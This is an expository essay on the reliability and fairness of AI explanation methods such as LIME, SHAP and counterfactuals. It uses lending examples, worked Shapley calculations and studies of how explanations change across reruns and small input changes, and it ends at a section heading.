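# Ethical risk assessment of explainable AI: robustness, fairness and evaluation of explanation methods

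## What explanation methods produce and what can go wrong

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for showing people why a computer system produced a particular output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points to an early example, MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a sizeable explanation component. Today's models are harder to explain because a neural network can contain millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction just by reading them. An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that takes a model and one of its predictions and returns a statement about why the model made it. Companies and public bodies use these statements to justify decisions, find errors in models and check models for discrimination, so it is important that they are correct.

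### One refusal, explained five ways

Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's risk of default from five inputs: income, existing debt, years in the current job, size of the loan and postcode. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. The average estimate is 14%. One applicant, whose estimate is 31%, is refused and asks why.

The lender could send her a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the prediction. Hers might list debt at +9 percentage points, income at +6, job tenure at +4, loan size at +1 and postcode at −3. These add up to 17, the gap between the average score and her own. SHAP, a family of methods that estimate each feature's average contribution over all subsets of the other features, produces lists that add up this way. LIME, another common method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for inputs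 close to her application. With either method, an entry such as "+9 for debt" does not show how much debt she would have to clear, though she might read it as advice.

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the lender's real model. It would give a loan applicant a rule, for example that the lender refuses people whose debt exceeds 40% of their income and who have held their job for less than two years. Surrogate fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models give the same output.

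The lender could instead offer a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a typical example in which the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This comes closest to what an applicant wants, which is recourse, or a way to get a different decision. The lender can also check it easily by rerunning the model with the lower debt. But it doesn't help someone who cannot pay down her debt and could have asked for a smaller loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, concede that a single counterfactual may be too restrictive and suggest offering several different ones.

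For images and text, the usual explanation highlights the pixels or words that mattered most. For images, this is called a saliency map. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, so a viewer learns which parts of the image the network uses but nothing about how it uses them.

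Last, the lender could write a sentence such as "We refused your application because of insufficient employment stability." Applicants will find this form the easiest to read, but it is the least closely tied to the model, since anyone can write such a sentence without consulting the model. Martens and colleagues use this phrase as their example of a bad explanation, in a case where the model does not use employment stability.

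### The terms

Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after training for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. With a paper scorecard, for example, a clerk adds up points for income and tenure and compares the total with a cut-off, so the calculation is itself the explanation. Martens and colleagues note the irony that post-hoc methods address a model's complexity by adding another complex layer.

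A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole. A good explanation of one kind may not serve as the other. For example, debt could be the strongest influence on the lender's model overall and still play no part in a particular refusal.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does for a given input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes a manager who rejects a proposed improvement, citing lack of budget, when he is really worried about how the change would affect his own role. His stated reason is plausible, but he would still refuse if the money were found. Similarly, a refused applicant who is given an unfaithful explanation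 can fix the stated problem, apply again and still be refused.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes. An approximate SHAP computation is unstable, for example, if it gives different lists of important features for the same applicant because the random seed was different. Robustness has no single agreed meaning. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) defines it as an explainer's ability to give consistent explanations for similar inputs. In the wider sense, it also covers reruns, retraining of the model and unusual inputs, so an explainer that is stable under some conditions is not robust if it goes wrong under others.

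A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, a first name usually indicates a person's sex, and a postcode may be strongly associated with race. Proxies can make explanations misleading. Rudin gives the example of models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race explicitly, and in all the datasets she has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race. A stand-in model could therefore imitate the predictions well with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, even though the original model contains no such rule. She thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race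 to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Her objection shows that the stand-in was poor evidence about which inputs COMPAS uses, but it does not settle whether relying on proxies for race is acceptable.

### Who pays for a wrong explanation

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people who want explanations by their relation to the system. Mortgage applicants are subject to a prediction but don't use the system themselves. Expert users act on predictions and may have to answer for the results. Regulators and courts are neither subject to the predictions nor users of the system, but they have to judge it. The paper argues that these groups want explanations for broadly ethical reasons: to give informed consent, to contest a decision, or to find out whether a system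 complies with the law.

A wrong explanation not only wastes the applicant's effort but can also deprive her of the chance to object. If the lender blames her job tenure when the model actually relied on an error in her debt record, she will not know to contest the record.

Users can err by dismissing an explanation or by relying on it too much. Martens and colleagues describe a loan officer who receives SHAP values for the 20 most important features but does not understand them. The officer believes that income is the only real reason for a refusal, and so ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. They also describe a judge who is persuaded by an explanation that lists unstable employment, lack of community support and a criminal record. The judge throws out a plea agreement, overlooking the model's prediction of a low risk of reoffending.

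Developers use explanations to find out whether a model works for the wrong reasons. Rudin cites a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of equipment, not the condition of the lungs. She allows that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this, which may be too generous. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc methods, cite later work by Adebayo and others that found such methods may fail to reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations. A developer who trusts a clean-looking explanation will release a model with the fault still in it, to the detriment of patients or borrowers.

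An auditor often sees what the audited company chooses to supply. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. It does not tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, so the bank has hidden illegal discrimination without saying anything false.

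All four cases share a limit that more faithful explanations would not remove. As McDermid and colleagues put it, XAI methods describe how a model arrives at its output but do not supply good reasons for that output. An explanation can show that debt weighs heavily in the score, but not whether it *should*. That question is for the people who chose the data and trained the model, and they remain answerable for it.

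### Explanations as a source of risk

Cases like these have led some researchers to treat explanations as needing their own risk assessment. *The data ethics challenges of explainable AI and their knowledge-based solutions* (2020) works through scenarios in which an explanation damages the values it is supposed to protect, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, lists explanation techniques among the sources of risk. Nannini and Huyskes give the fullest account in *Nullius in explanans* (2025). They argue that algorithmic explanation alone may not deal with the social and technical risks to the factual accuracy and informativeness of explanations. They review the literature and identify three groups of technical risk, which concern robustness, fairness and evaluation. They also identify risks that come from the context,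 including security, accountability and how people receive explanations, and propose a layered framework, so far theoretical, for managing both kinds of risk.

In the lender's case, a robustness fault would be an explanation that attributes the decision on the same application to debt one day and to income the next. An attacker can also cause such a fault deliberately. The 2024 catalogue describes imperceptible noise, added to an image, that changes the explanation to one the attacker chooses without changing the model's output.

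Fairness here means the fairness of the explanations, which is separate from that of the decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, require that people who are alike in everything relevant to the task face the same distribution of explanations, whatever their protected attributes. A lender could refuse men and women at equal rates and still break this rule if its explanations were accurate for men but close to guesswork for women. The bank that withheld the counterfactual about gender had a different fault, because its explanation hid an unfair decision.

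Explanations are hard to evaluate. A lender can check its model's predictions by waiting to see who repays, but no later event will show whether an explanation such as "debt +9" was correct. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for these methods but grants that researchers rarely have a true explanation to compare against and still dispute whether one exists. This difficulty makes the other faults worse. Running a method twice reveals instability, but it doesn't catch an explanation that is wrong in the same way every time.

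*Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research* (Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta, 2024) reviewed 410 papers that touch on both XAI and ethics and found that their engagement with ethical theory was limited and often superficial.

### Readable models, and the reply

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can read. One reason she gives is that an explanation that reproduced a model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary. Any explanation of a black box therefore "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation model agrees with the lender's model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are among those affected.

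Rudin also disputes the usual defence of black boxes, calling it a myth that accuracy necessarily falls as models become more readable, especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as loan applications. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the large gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. Her best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, and a much simpler model. The simpler model predicts arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of true and false positives. COMPAS's many inputs also leave more room for mistakes. If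 clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of 130-entry questionnaires will contain at least one error.

A program called CORELS found those rules. It searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Searches like this are hard to compute, and Rudin concedes as much. She also concedes that readable models take expertise which many organisations lack, and that a company cannot easily charge for three rules anyone can copy. Hence her proposal for a mandate: no black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only oblige sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models do.

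Comparisons by other researchers partly support Rudin. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Johansson and others, writing before Rudin, compared models on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks and found that opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that models that explicitly optimise for sparse structure took significantly longer to train, which supports her concession about effort.

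Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without exactly matching how the model works. Doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet patients and colleagues rely on them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Senoner and others in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI system included saliency maps than when it didn't. Oh similarly argues that in science, an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test.

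This argument has some merit, but it applies poorly to lending. A radiologist who gets a rough hint about where to look can check it against the image, and a scientist can run an experiment. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot check the explanation and has to act on it, and Hatherley and colleagues themselves accept that insincere reasons cannot reliably guide action. A better reply to Rudin is probably that her logical argument applies more strongly to some kinds of explanation than to others. It works against stand-in models that are supposed to reproduce a black box on every input. A counterfactual is a much narrower claim that the lender can verify exactly, though its weakness is that it leaves information out.

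A model is interpretable only for a particular audience with particular goals, according to Zhou and Danks, whose argument is summarised in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025). Logistic regression is a standard example of a readable model, but its coefficients act on the logarithm of the odds, not on the probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) found in a study with 36 participants that people coped better with an alternative designed to be simpler to read. A readable model can also discriminate. The first of the three rules that match COMPAS applies only to men, and in many countries a bank could not lawfully use sex in that way. The bank's auditor could, however, see the problem by reading the rule, without an explanation method.

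## How one prediction can receive several different attributions

An auditor who cannot read a model's rules has to test the model by feeding in records and noting the outputs, as LIME and SHAP do. Both methods have settings that change the scores they produce. Two analysts could apply the same method to the same rejected application with different settings and name different causes, without either making a mistake. An applicant who receives the scores seldom learns which settings were used.

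### LIME step by step

LIME begins with the applicant's record and invents thousands of others by varying its values at random, guided by how those values vary in the training data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used 5,000 invented records for each explanation. LIME runs the model on all of them and gives each one a weight, which is larger the closer the record is to the applicant's own. It then fits a linear function to the model's outputs by choosing the numbers a and b that make this sum as small as possible:

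Σ w(z) × [f(z) − a − b·z]²

The sum runs over the invented records z. f(z) is the model's output, w(z) is the weight, and b·z is the total of the record's values, each multiplied by its own coefficient. These coefficients are the explanation, and most versions add a penalty that keeps them small or sets some to zero.

How quickly the weights fall with distance can decide the result, but users seldom see this setting. Suppose a model refuses everyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, and the applicant's debt is 45%. If only invented applicants between 42% and 48% carry weight, the model refuses all of them, so the fitted line is flat and debt scores zero. If applicants spread evenly between 30% and 60% count equally, the line rises by about 0.044 for each percentage point of debt. Both answers are defensible, because debt did cause the refusal but a very small change in debt would not reverse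 it.

LIME's software also sorts each continuous feature into four bins unless the user turns this off. A score for age then refers to being in the applicant's age bracket, not to age itself. In Patel's experiment, the linear function reproduced only a median 62% of the variation in the model's outputs near the applicant's record with the bins, and about 54% without them. Because LIME generates its records at random, a second run with a different random seed gives somewhat different coefficients.

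### The Shapley formula

SHAP takes its scores from a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Imagine the employees arriving one at a time in a random order. An employee's Shapley value is the average change in profit when she arrives, taken over every possible order. In SHAP, the features replace the employees and the model's output replaces the profit. The score of feature i is

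φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S and d is the total number of features. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The second is the change when i joins them, and v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known.

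SHAP is appealing partly because a theorem shows that its formula is the only one that meets four conditions together. The scores must add up to the full output minus the output with no features known. Features that contribute equally must score equally, and a feature that never changes v must score zero. When two games are added together, each feature's score must equal the sum of its scores in the separate games. But the theorem doesn't determine which v to use, and most of the problems with SHAP come from that choice.

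Computing the formula exactly becomes slow as inputs are added, because a model with five inputs has 32 sets of features and one with 20 has more than a million. Kernel SHAP, a common version that works with any model, therefore evaluates only a sample of the sets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. The number of sets sampled and the random seed are two more settings that can change the scores, and the applicant isn't told about either.

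A model also cannot run with blank fields, so to find v(S), SHAP has to fill in the absent features, usually with values from a collection of real records called the background data. A simpler method uses one fixed record, or baseline, but the choice can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model whose output is 10 points lower for men than for women. With a baseline of all zeros, a man's sex receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the model and the man are the same. Using the average record as the baseline removes this discrepancy in a linear model, but that record has a sex halfway between male and female, a value that never appears in the training data.

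Encoding can also determine how many scores there are. Patel's census data have 12 features, but the model turns every category into its own yes-or-no column, giving it 106 columns. An analyst who explained those columns would get 15 separate scores for occupation. LIME, which varies each column separately, would also generate records of people with two occupations or none.

### A model that looks only at the district

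A small example shows how much attributions can depend on the way missing feature values are filled in. Suppose a model refuses every applicant who lives in district D and accepts all others. Half of all applicants live in D, and half belong to group G. Of G's members, 90% live in D, compared with 10% of other applicants. The model receives each applicant's district and group membership but ignores group membership. It refuses a member of G who lives in D, and she asks how much each feature contributed to the decision.

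A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The value v is 1 when both her group and her district are known. It is also 1 when only her district is known, because the model uses nothing else. When neither is known, v is 0.5, the share of all applicants whom the model refuses. The remaining case is when only her group is known.

Independent filling draws the missing district from all applicants, regardless of what else is known about her. Half of them live in D, so v is 0.5. Conditional filling instead draws the district only from applicants who share her known features. Since 90% of G live in D, v is then 0.9.

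| Known features | v, independent filling | v, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| District | 1 | 1 |
| Group | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Two features can arrive in only two orders, so each score is the average of two changes. Independent filling gives

district = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
group = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and conditional filling gives

district = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3
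group = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between her result and the average. Conditional filling would give a refused applicant from outside G different values, 0.7 for district and −0.2 for group, although the model refused both people for living in D. The zero under independent filling correctly reflects that the model ignores group membership, but it does not show whether the model discriminates.

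Independent filling makes the district's score depend on the background data. If a share b of the background records come from D, then v is b both when nothing is known and when only the group is known. The district's score is therefore ½(1 − b) + ½(1 − b), or 1 − b. With all applicants as background, the score is 0.5. If the background contains only members of G, it is 0.1. If it contains only approved applicants, none of whom live in D, the score is 1. If it contains only refused applicants, all of whom live in D, the score is 0, even though the district is the only feature the model uses. The scores differ because each background compares the applicant with different people.

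The district's score also varies by chance, because a random sample of 100 applicants will rarely contain exactly 50 from D. Across samples, the share from D and the district's score each have a standard deviation of 0.05.

With conditional filling, the scores depend on which features the analyst includes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) prove in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the scores of all the others. Suppose the analyst adds a postcode that identifies the district perfectly. The group's score drops from 0.2 to 0.13, and district and postcode get 0.18 each, even though every decision stays the same. Together, the two copies score 0.37, more than the 0.3 that the district had alone.

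### The dispute over absent features

Researchers usually call independent filling "marginal" or "interventional", and some call conditional filling "observational". Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two give the same v only when the features are independent, which is rare in data about people. A user may not know which one the software applies. According to Kumar and colleagues, SHAP's original definition uses conditional filling, but the Kernel SHAP algorithm approximates independent filling because conditional filling is much harder to compute.

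Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a "catch-22". Conditional filling gives credit to features that the model doesn't use, like the 0.2 for group membership. Some researchers welcome this because it can reveal that a model relies on a proxy, while others think it absurd. Conditional filling also requires estimating how the absent features are distributed for every possible set of known ones, and real datasets have too few examples for that. Very few people in any dataset are exactly 5.879 feet tall, for instance, so conditioning on that height leaves almost nobody to average over.

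Independent filling runs the model on off-distribution inputs. It combines some of the applicant's own values with values from somebody else's record, which may describe a person who could not exist. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. A model has learned nothing about such people in training, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary, yet SHAP averages that output into the scores.

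This does no harm in the district example, because the model ignores group membership for everyone. But suppose that all members of G lived in D and nobody else did. A model that refuses people who live in D would then make the same decisions as one that refuses people who live in D or belong to G. Independent filling scores the district-only model at 0.5 for district and 0 for group, and the other model at 0.25 for each. The scores differ only because independent filling includes nonexistent members of G who live outside D, whom the two models would treat differently. Conditional filling gives both models 0.25 for each feature.

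Whether this counts against independent filling depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor might well want to know that one model contains a rule about G, even if the rule has not yet affected anybody. But it is odd for the explanation of a decision about a real applicant to depend on made-up applicants. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who built discriminatory models that show no discrimination on these artificial inputs.

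In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg, reply that each kind of filling suits a different purpose. They recommend independent filling for finding out what a particular model does and conditional filling for learning about the world from the data, and they support each recommendation with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent filling. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model independent filling gives each feature a score equal to its coefficient times its distance from the average, which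 is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to the average. The experiment illustrates what independent filling measures more than it tests whether applicants would benefit, and many applicants could not move their features to the average.

For the second experiment, Chen and colleagues chose a case that should favour conditional filling. They used gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each group of correlated genes. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes than independent filling because it spread credit to the correlated genes that the model had left out. But conditional filling was unnecessary with a different linear model, which spreads credit itself and did about as well with independent filling. That model took seconds to fit, whereas the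 conditional calculation took six hours.

Rozenfeld, who works at the bank Capital One, goes further and argues that conditional filling is unsound when features are correlated. He shows that with two features, its scores are the average of the scores from two causal stories. In the district example, one story is that living in D makes people members of G, which gives 0.5 for district and 0 for group. The other is that belonging to G leads people to live in D, which gives 0.1 for district and 0.4 for group. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2. The first story is implausible, and it contradicts the second. By contrast, he regards the off-distribution problem as a practical one that better data or better-behaved models can reduce.

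His argument is strong against reading the 0.2 as an effect of group membership. It is weaker against someone who only wants to know how much a person's group reveals about the decision, because that question isn't about causes. Independent filling seems better for telling a refused applicant what the lender's model did with her data, provided the lender checks how often it produces people who could not exist.

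A prediction can receive more than one attribution even when the features are independent. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent inputs that average zero. Every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value, so inputs of 10, 1 and 1 each score 3.3. They trace such results to the condition about sums of games, which has little intuitive meaning for models that do not simply add up their inputs. Dropping that condition allows other ways of dividing the credit.

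### Rerunning SHAP on the same person

Rerunning SHAP on the district model changes only the size of the district's score, but on realistic models it can change which feature ranks first. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It uses the term "explanation multiplicity" for cases where repeated runs of the same procedure give different explanations of one prediction.

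They trained five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on four datasets about credit, income and diabetes. One random seed controlled model training and another controlled the choice of background records, so they could vary one and hold the other fixed. For the reruns, they kept the trained model and explained each person's prediction five times, each time with 100 background records, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. The five runs gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person.

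They compared the pairs in three ways. The first is the distance between the two lists of scores, which measures how much the sizes of the scores changed. The second uses only the three highest-ranked features and equals 1 minus the fraction of features in either top-three list that appear in both. Replacing one feature gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and replacing all three gives 1. The third, rank-biased overlap, compares the full rankings but gives more weight to the top places. For each measure, they simulated random lists to obtain a threshold and counted how many pairs exceeded it. The threshold for the top-three measure is below 0.5, so replacing even one feature counts.

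By the sizes of the scores, SHAP looked perfectly stable, and the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. The top-three lists told against this. For the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the list changed in 28% of pairs on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes, 24% on ACS Income and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 credit records. The single most important feature often changed too:

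| Dataset | People explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose top feature changed within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

If a lender used this network on the Give Me Some Credit data and reported one main reason for each decision, that reason would depend on the seed for about two thirds of people. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many scores are small and close together, so small changes can reorder them, but they did not measure the gaps between each person's scores. For several types of model, explanations on this dataset were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

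The 0% for sizes offers limited reassurance. For ten features, the formula sets the threshold at about 0.12 in units of probability, and scores can easily swap ranks while changing by less than that.

The opening example is an applicant in the German Credit data whose attributions vary far more between runs than is typical. The network gives this applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run lists the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another lists savings, checking account and credit history. Across five runs, existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant in the same data, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

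The study is also limited because its reruns can differ for reasons other than the background records. When Kernel SHAP samples only some of the sets of features, its seed setting does not control the sampling. This matters most for German Credit, where 16 features give 65,536 sets and the program evaluated at most 1,024. Give Me Some Credit has ten features and only 1,024 sets, all of which the program could evaluate, so the instability there probably comes mostly from the background records.

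### Sorting ages into brackets

Before running SHAP or LIME, analysts choose whether to sort a continuous feature into bins. An earlier study by Hwang and others, from 2025, found that binning can change the feature's SHAP score considerably. Patel asked whether binning affects LIME scores in the same way, and whether the change is larger than a rerun alone would produce.

The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It was trained on 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the trained model fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bracket before the model received it. The six conditions used three, five or ten brackets, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three brackets of equal width, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. For 120 people,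 Patel compared the change in the age score with a noise floor, which was the change from rerunning the explainer on the original ages.

SHAP's age score changed by more than its noise floor in all six conditions, by median factors of 2.4 to 59. LIME's did so in only two, both with three brackets, and in one of those the excess disappears if the scores are expressed as shares of the total. The rankings hardly changed under either method. In every condition, the median correlation between the old and new rankings was at least 0.979, and the median overlap between the top-three lists was complete. The model's classifications changed for at most 5.8% of people. Depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in their SHAP age score but kept the same classification, so a lender that checked only its model's accuracy after such a step would miss these changes.

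This doesn't make LIME the safer method. On a comparable scale, its scores varied about five times as much between reruns as SHAP's did, and this noise could hide a real effect. A straight line fitted across several brackets may also smooth out the steps between them. SHAP scores must add up to the model's output minus the average, so any change in output must appear in them, whereas LIME can absorb it in the constant a. Patel's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The change in SHAP's scores is not an error either, because the model did receive a different age. Patel proves that Kernel SHAP gives the same scores as it would for the original model applied to a person of the bracketed age, with the ages in the background data bracketed too.

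In the two 2026 studies, Hwang and colleagues found stable sizes and unstable rankings, and Patel found the reverse. They judged changes against different standards, which explains much of the disagreement. Patel's largest median change in SHAP's age score was 0.0215, which is 59 times Patel's noise floor but only about a sixth of the threshold that Hwang and colleagues would apply to the scores of ten features taken together. Patel's reruns also appear to have kept the same 40 background records and redrawn only the sets of features. With the district model, a fresh draw of 40 records would typically move the district's score by 0.08. Including this variation might well raise the noise floor and reduce SHAP's lead over it. Patel's results also come from one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so the steady rankings may not hold for data in which the leading scores are close together.

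### What more computation can fix

More background records reduce the noise but require more computation. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background from 100 records to 1,600 on Give Me Some Credit with the FT-Transformer, the share of pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49% to 19%. The larger background takes 16 times as many model queries, and a single run with 100 records had already taken about 24 hours for 9,000 people on one graphics processor. On the small Diabetes dataset, they could use all 313 training records, and the disagreement above the threshold fell to zero. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of pairs still differed under most methods for the two neural networks even with every training record in the background, because Kernel SHAP was still sampling the sets of features. Evaluating more sets would reduce this remaining disagreement.

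For linear models and tree ensembles, analysts can avoid sampling the sets. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues lists algorithms for both that compute the scores exactly for a given background under independent filling. For other models, averaging several runs reduces the noise, and reporting the range shows how much remains. Hwang and colleagues recommend publishing such ranges instead of a single run. Using more invented records also reduces LIME's noise. Fixing the seed only hides the other attributions that the same procedure could have produced.

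Some remedies make reruns agree by changing what the explanations measure. Hwang and colleagues replaced the randomly chosen background records with 100 cluster centres, a standard way to summarise a dataset, and reruns then agreed closely. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 89% of the explanations had a different top three features from the explanation based on the full training data, compared with 6% for randomly chosen records. An organisation that tested only for agreement between reruns would pick the cluster centres.

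Taking a larger sample does not determine whose records belong in the background. In the district example, a larger sample of all applicants brings the district's score closer to 0.5, and a larger sample of G's members brings it closer to 0.1. Likewise, more data improves the estimates of 0.3 and 0.2 from conditional filling but does not move them closer to 0.5 and 0. More data also does not determine how to encode the features, whether to count a postcode separately from a district, or at what distance LIME should stop giving weight to its invented records.

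Sarpong and Commey argue that every published attribution should come with a record of these choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist. For the refused applicant in district D, the record would show that her score of 0.5 compares her with all applicants, that the lender filled in absent features independently, and how many background records it used.

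## Instability when the input or the model changes slightly

A lender can fix the seed, the background records and every other setting and still give two nearly identical applicants different reasons. It can also give the same applicant different reasons in March and September because it retrained its model in between. Sometimes the explainer causes these differences, and sometimes the explanations accurately describe a model that behaves erratically. Distinguishing the two cases takes some care.

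### Measuring sensitivity to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to measure how much explanations vary around a given input. If e(x) is the list of scores that explains input x, their measure is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where x′ ranges over all inputs within a small distance of x, and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. L(x) is the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input anywhere near x. Mathematicians call it a local Lipschitz constant, and a lower value means a more stable explanation.

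Suppose an explanation gives an applicant's debt, measured as a percentage of income, a score of +9 and her income a score of +6. An otherwise identical applicant whose debt is one percentage point lower gets +6 and +10. The explanations are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart and the inputs 1 apart, so L is at least 5. If the analyst had recorded debt as a fraction instead of a percentage, the inputs would be 0.01 apart and the ratio would be 500. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola name no ideal value for L because what is reasonable depends on the application. They use it only to compare methods.

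Checking every neighbour is impossible, so the search for the worst one used 200 trials for fast methods and 40 for LIME and SHAP, and the true maximum could be higher than the one found. The COMPAS data consist of categories, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so about 600 real records were compared with one another instead.

LIME and other methods that probe the model with altered inputs were generally less stable than methods that use its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. LIME's variation between reruns may explain part of its poor result, since that noise does not shrink as x′ approaches x and so inflates the ratio. Gradient methods could also be unstable. A network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff and a nearly indistinguishable copy probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet their saliency maps were remarkably different.

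### How a slope can swing while the output barely moves

Take a model with one input and the output

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The second term never exceeds 0.01, so a graph of f looks like a straight line. But its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11. The slope is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314, although the output rises by only 0.00314 between them. If an explanation reports the slope, an applicant at the first point would learn that the feature strongly raises her score, while an applicant at the second would learn that it strongly lowers his. The ratio L is at least 20 / 0.00314, or about 6,400.

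The ranking of features can also change. If the model had a second feature with a constant slope of 5, the first feature would rank above it at x = 0 and below it at x = 0.0016. SHAP would be much steadier here. With one feature, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output, so it would change by 0.00314 between x = 0 and x = 0.00314.

A saliency map for an image network can change substantially even when the prediction does not. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, compared saliency maps for 512 correctly classified photographs before and after changes too small to see. The predicted labels stayed the same, but after random noise alone, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes designed to alter the map had a larger effect.

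The 30% figure probably overstates what a viewer would notice. An appendix to the same paper shows that with random noise, the maps kept their overall shape and only small patches changed. The designed changes were more serious because they could move the highlighted area from a truck to the cloud above it.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the explanation map for a picture of a dog closely resemble the map for a cat. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, while the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey called such manipulation well documented.

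### Curvature

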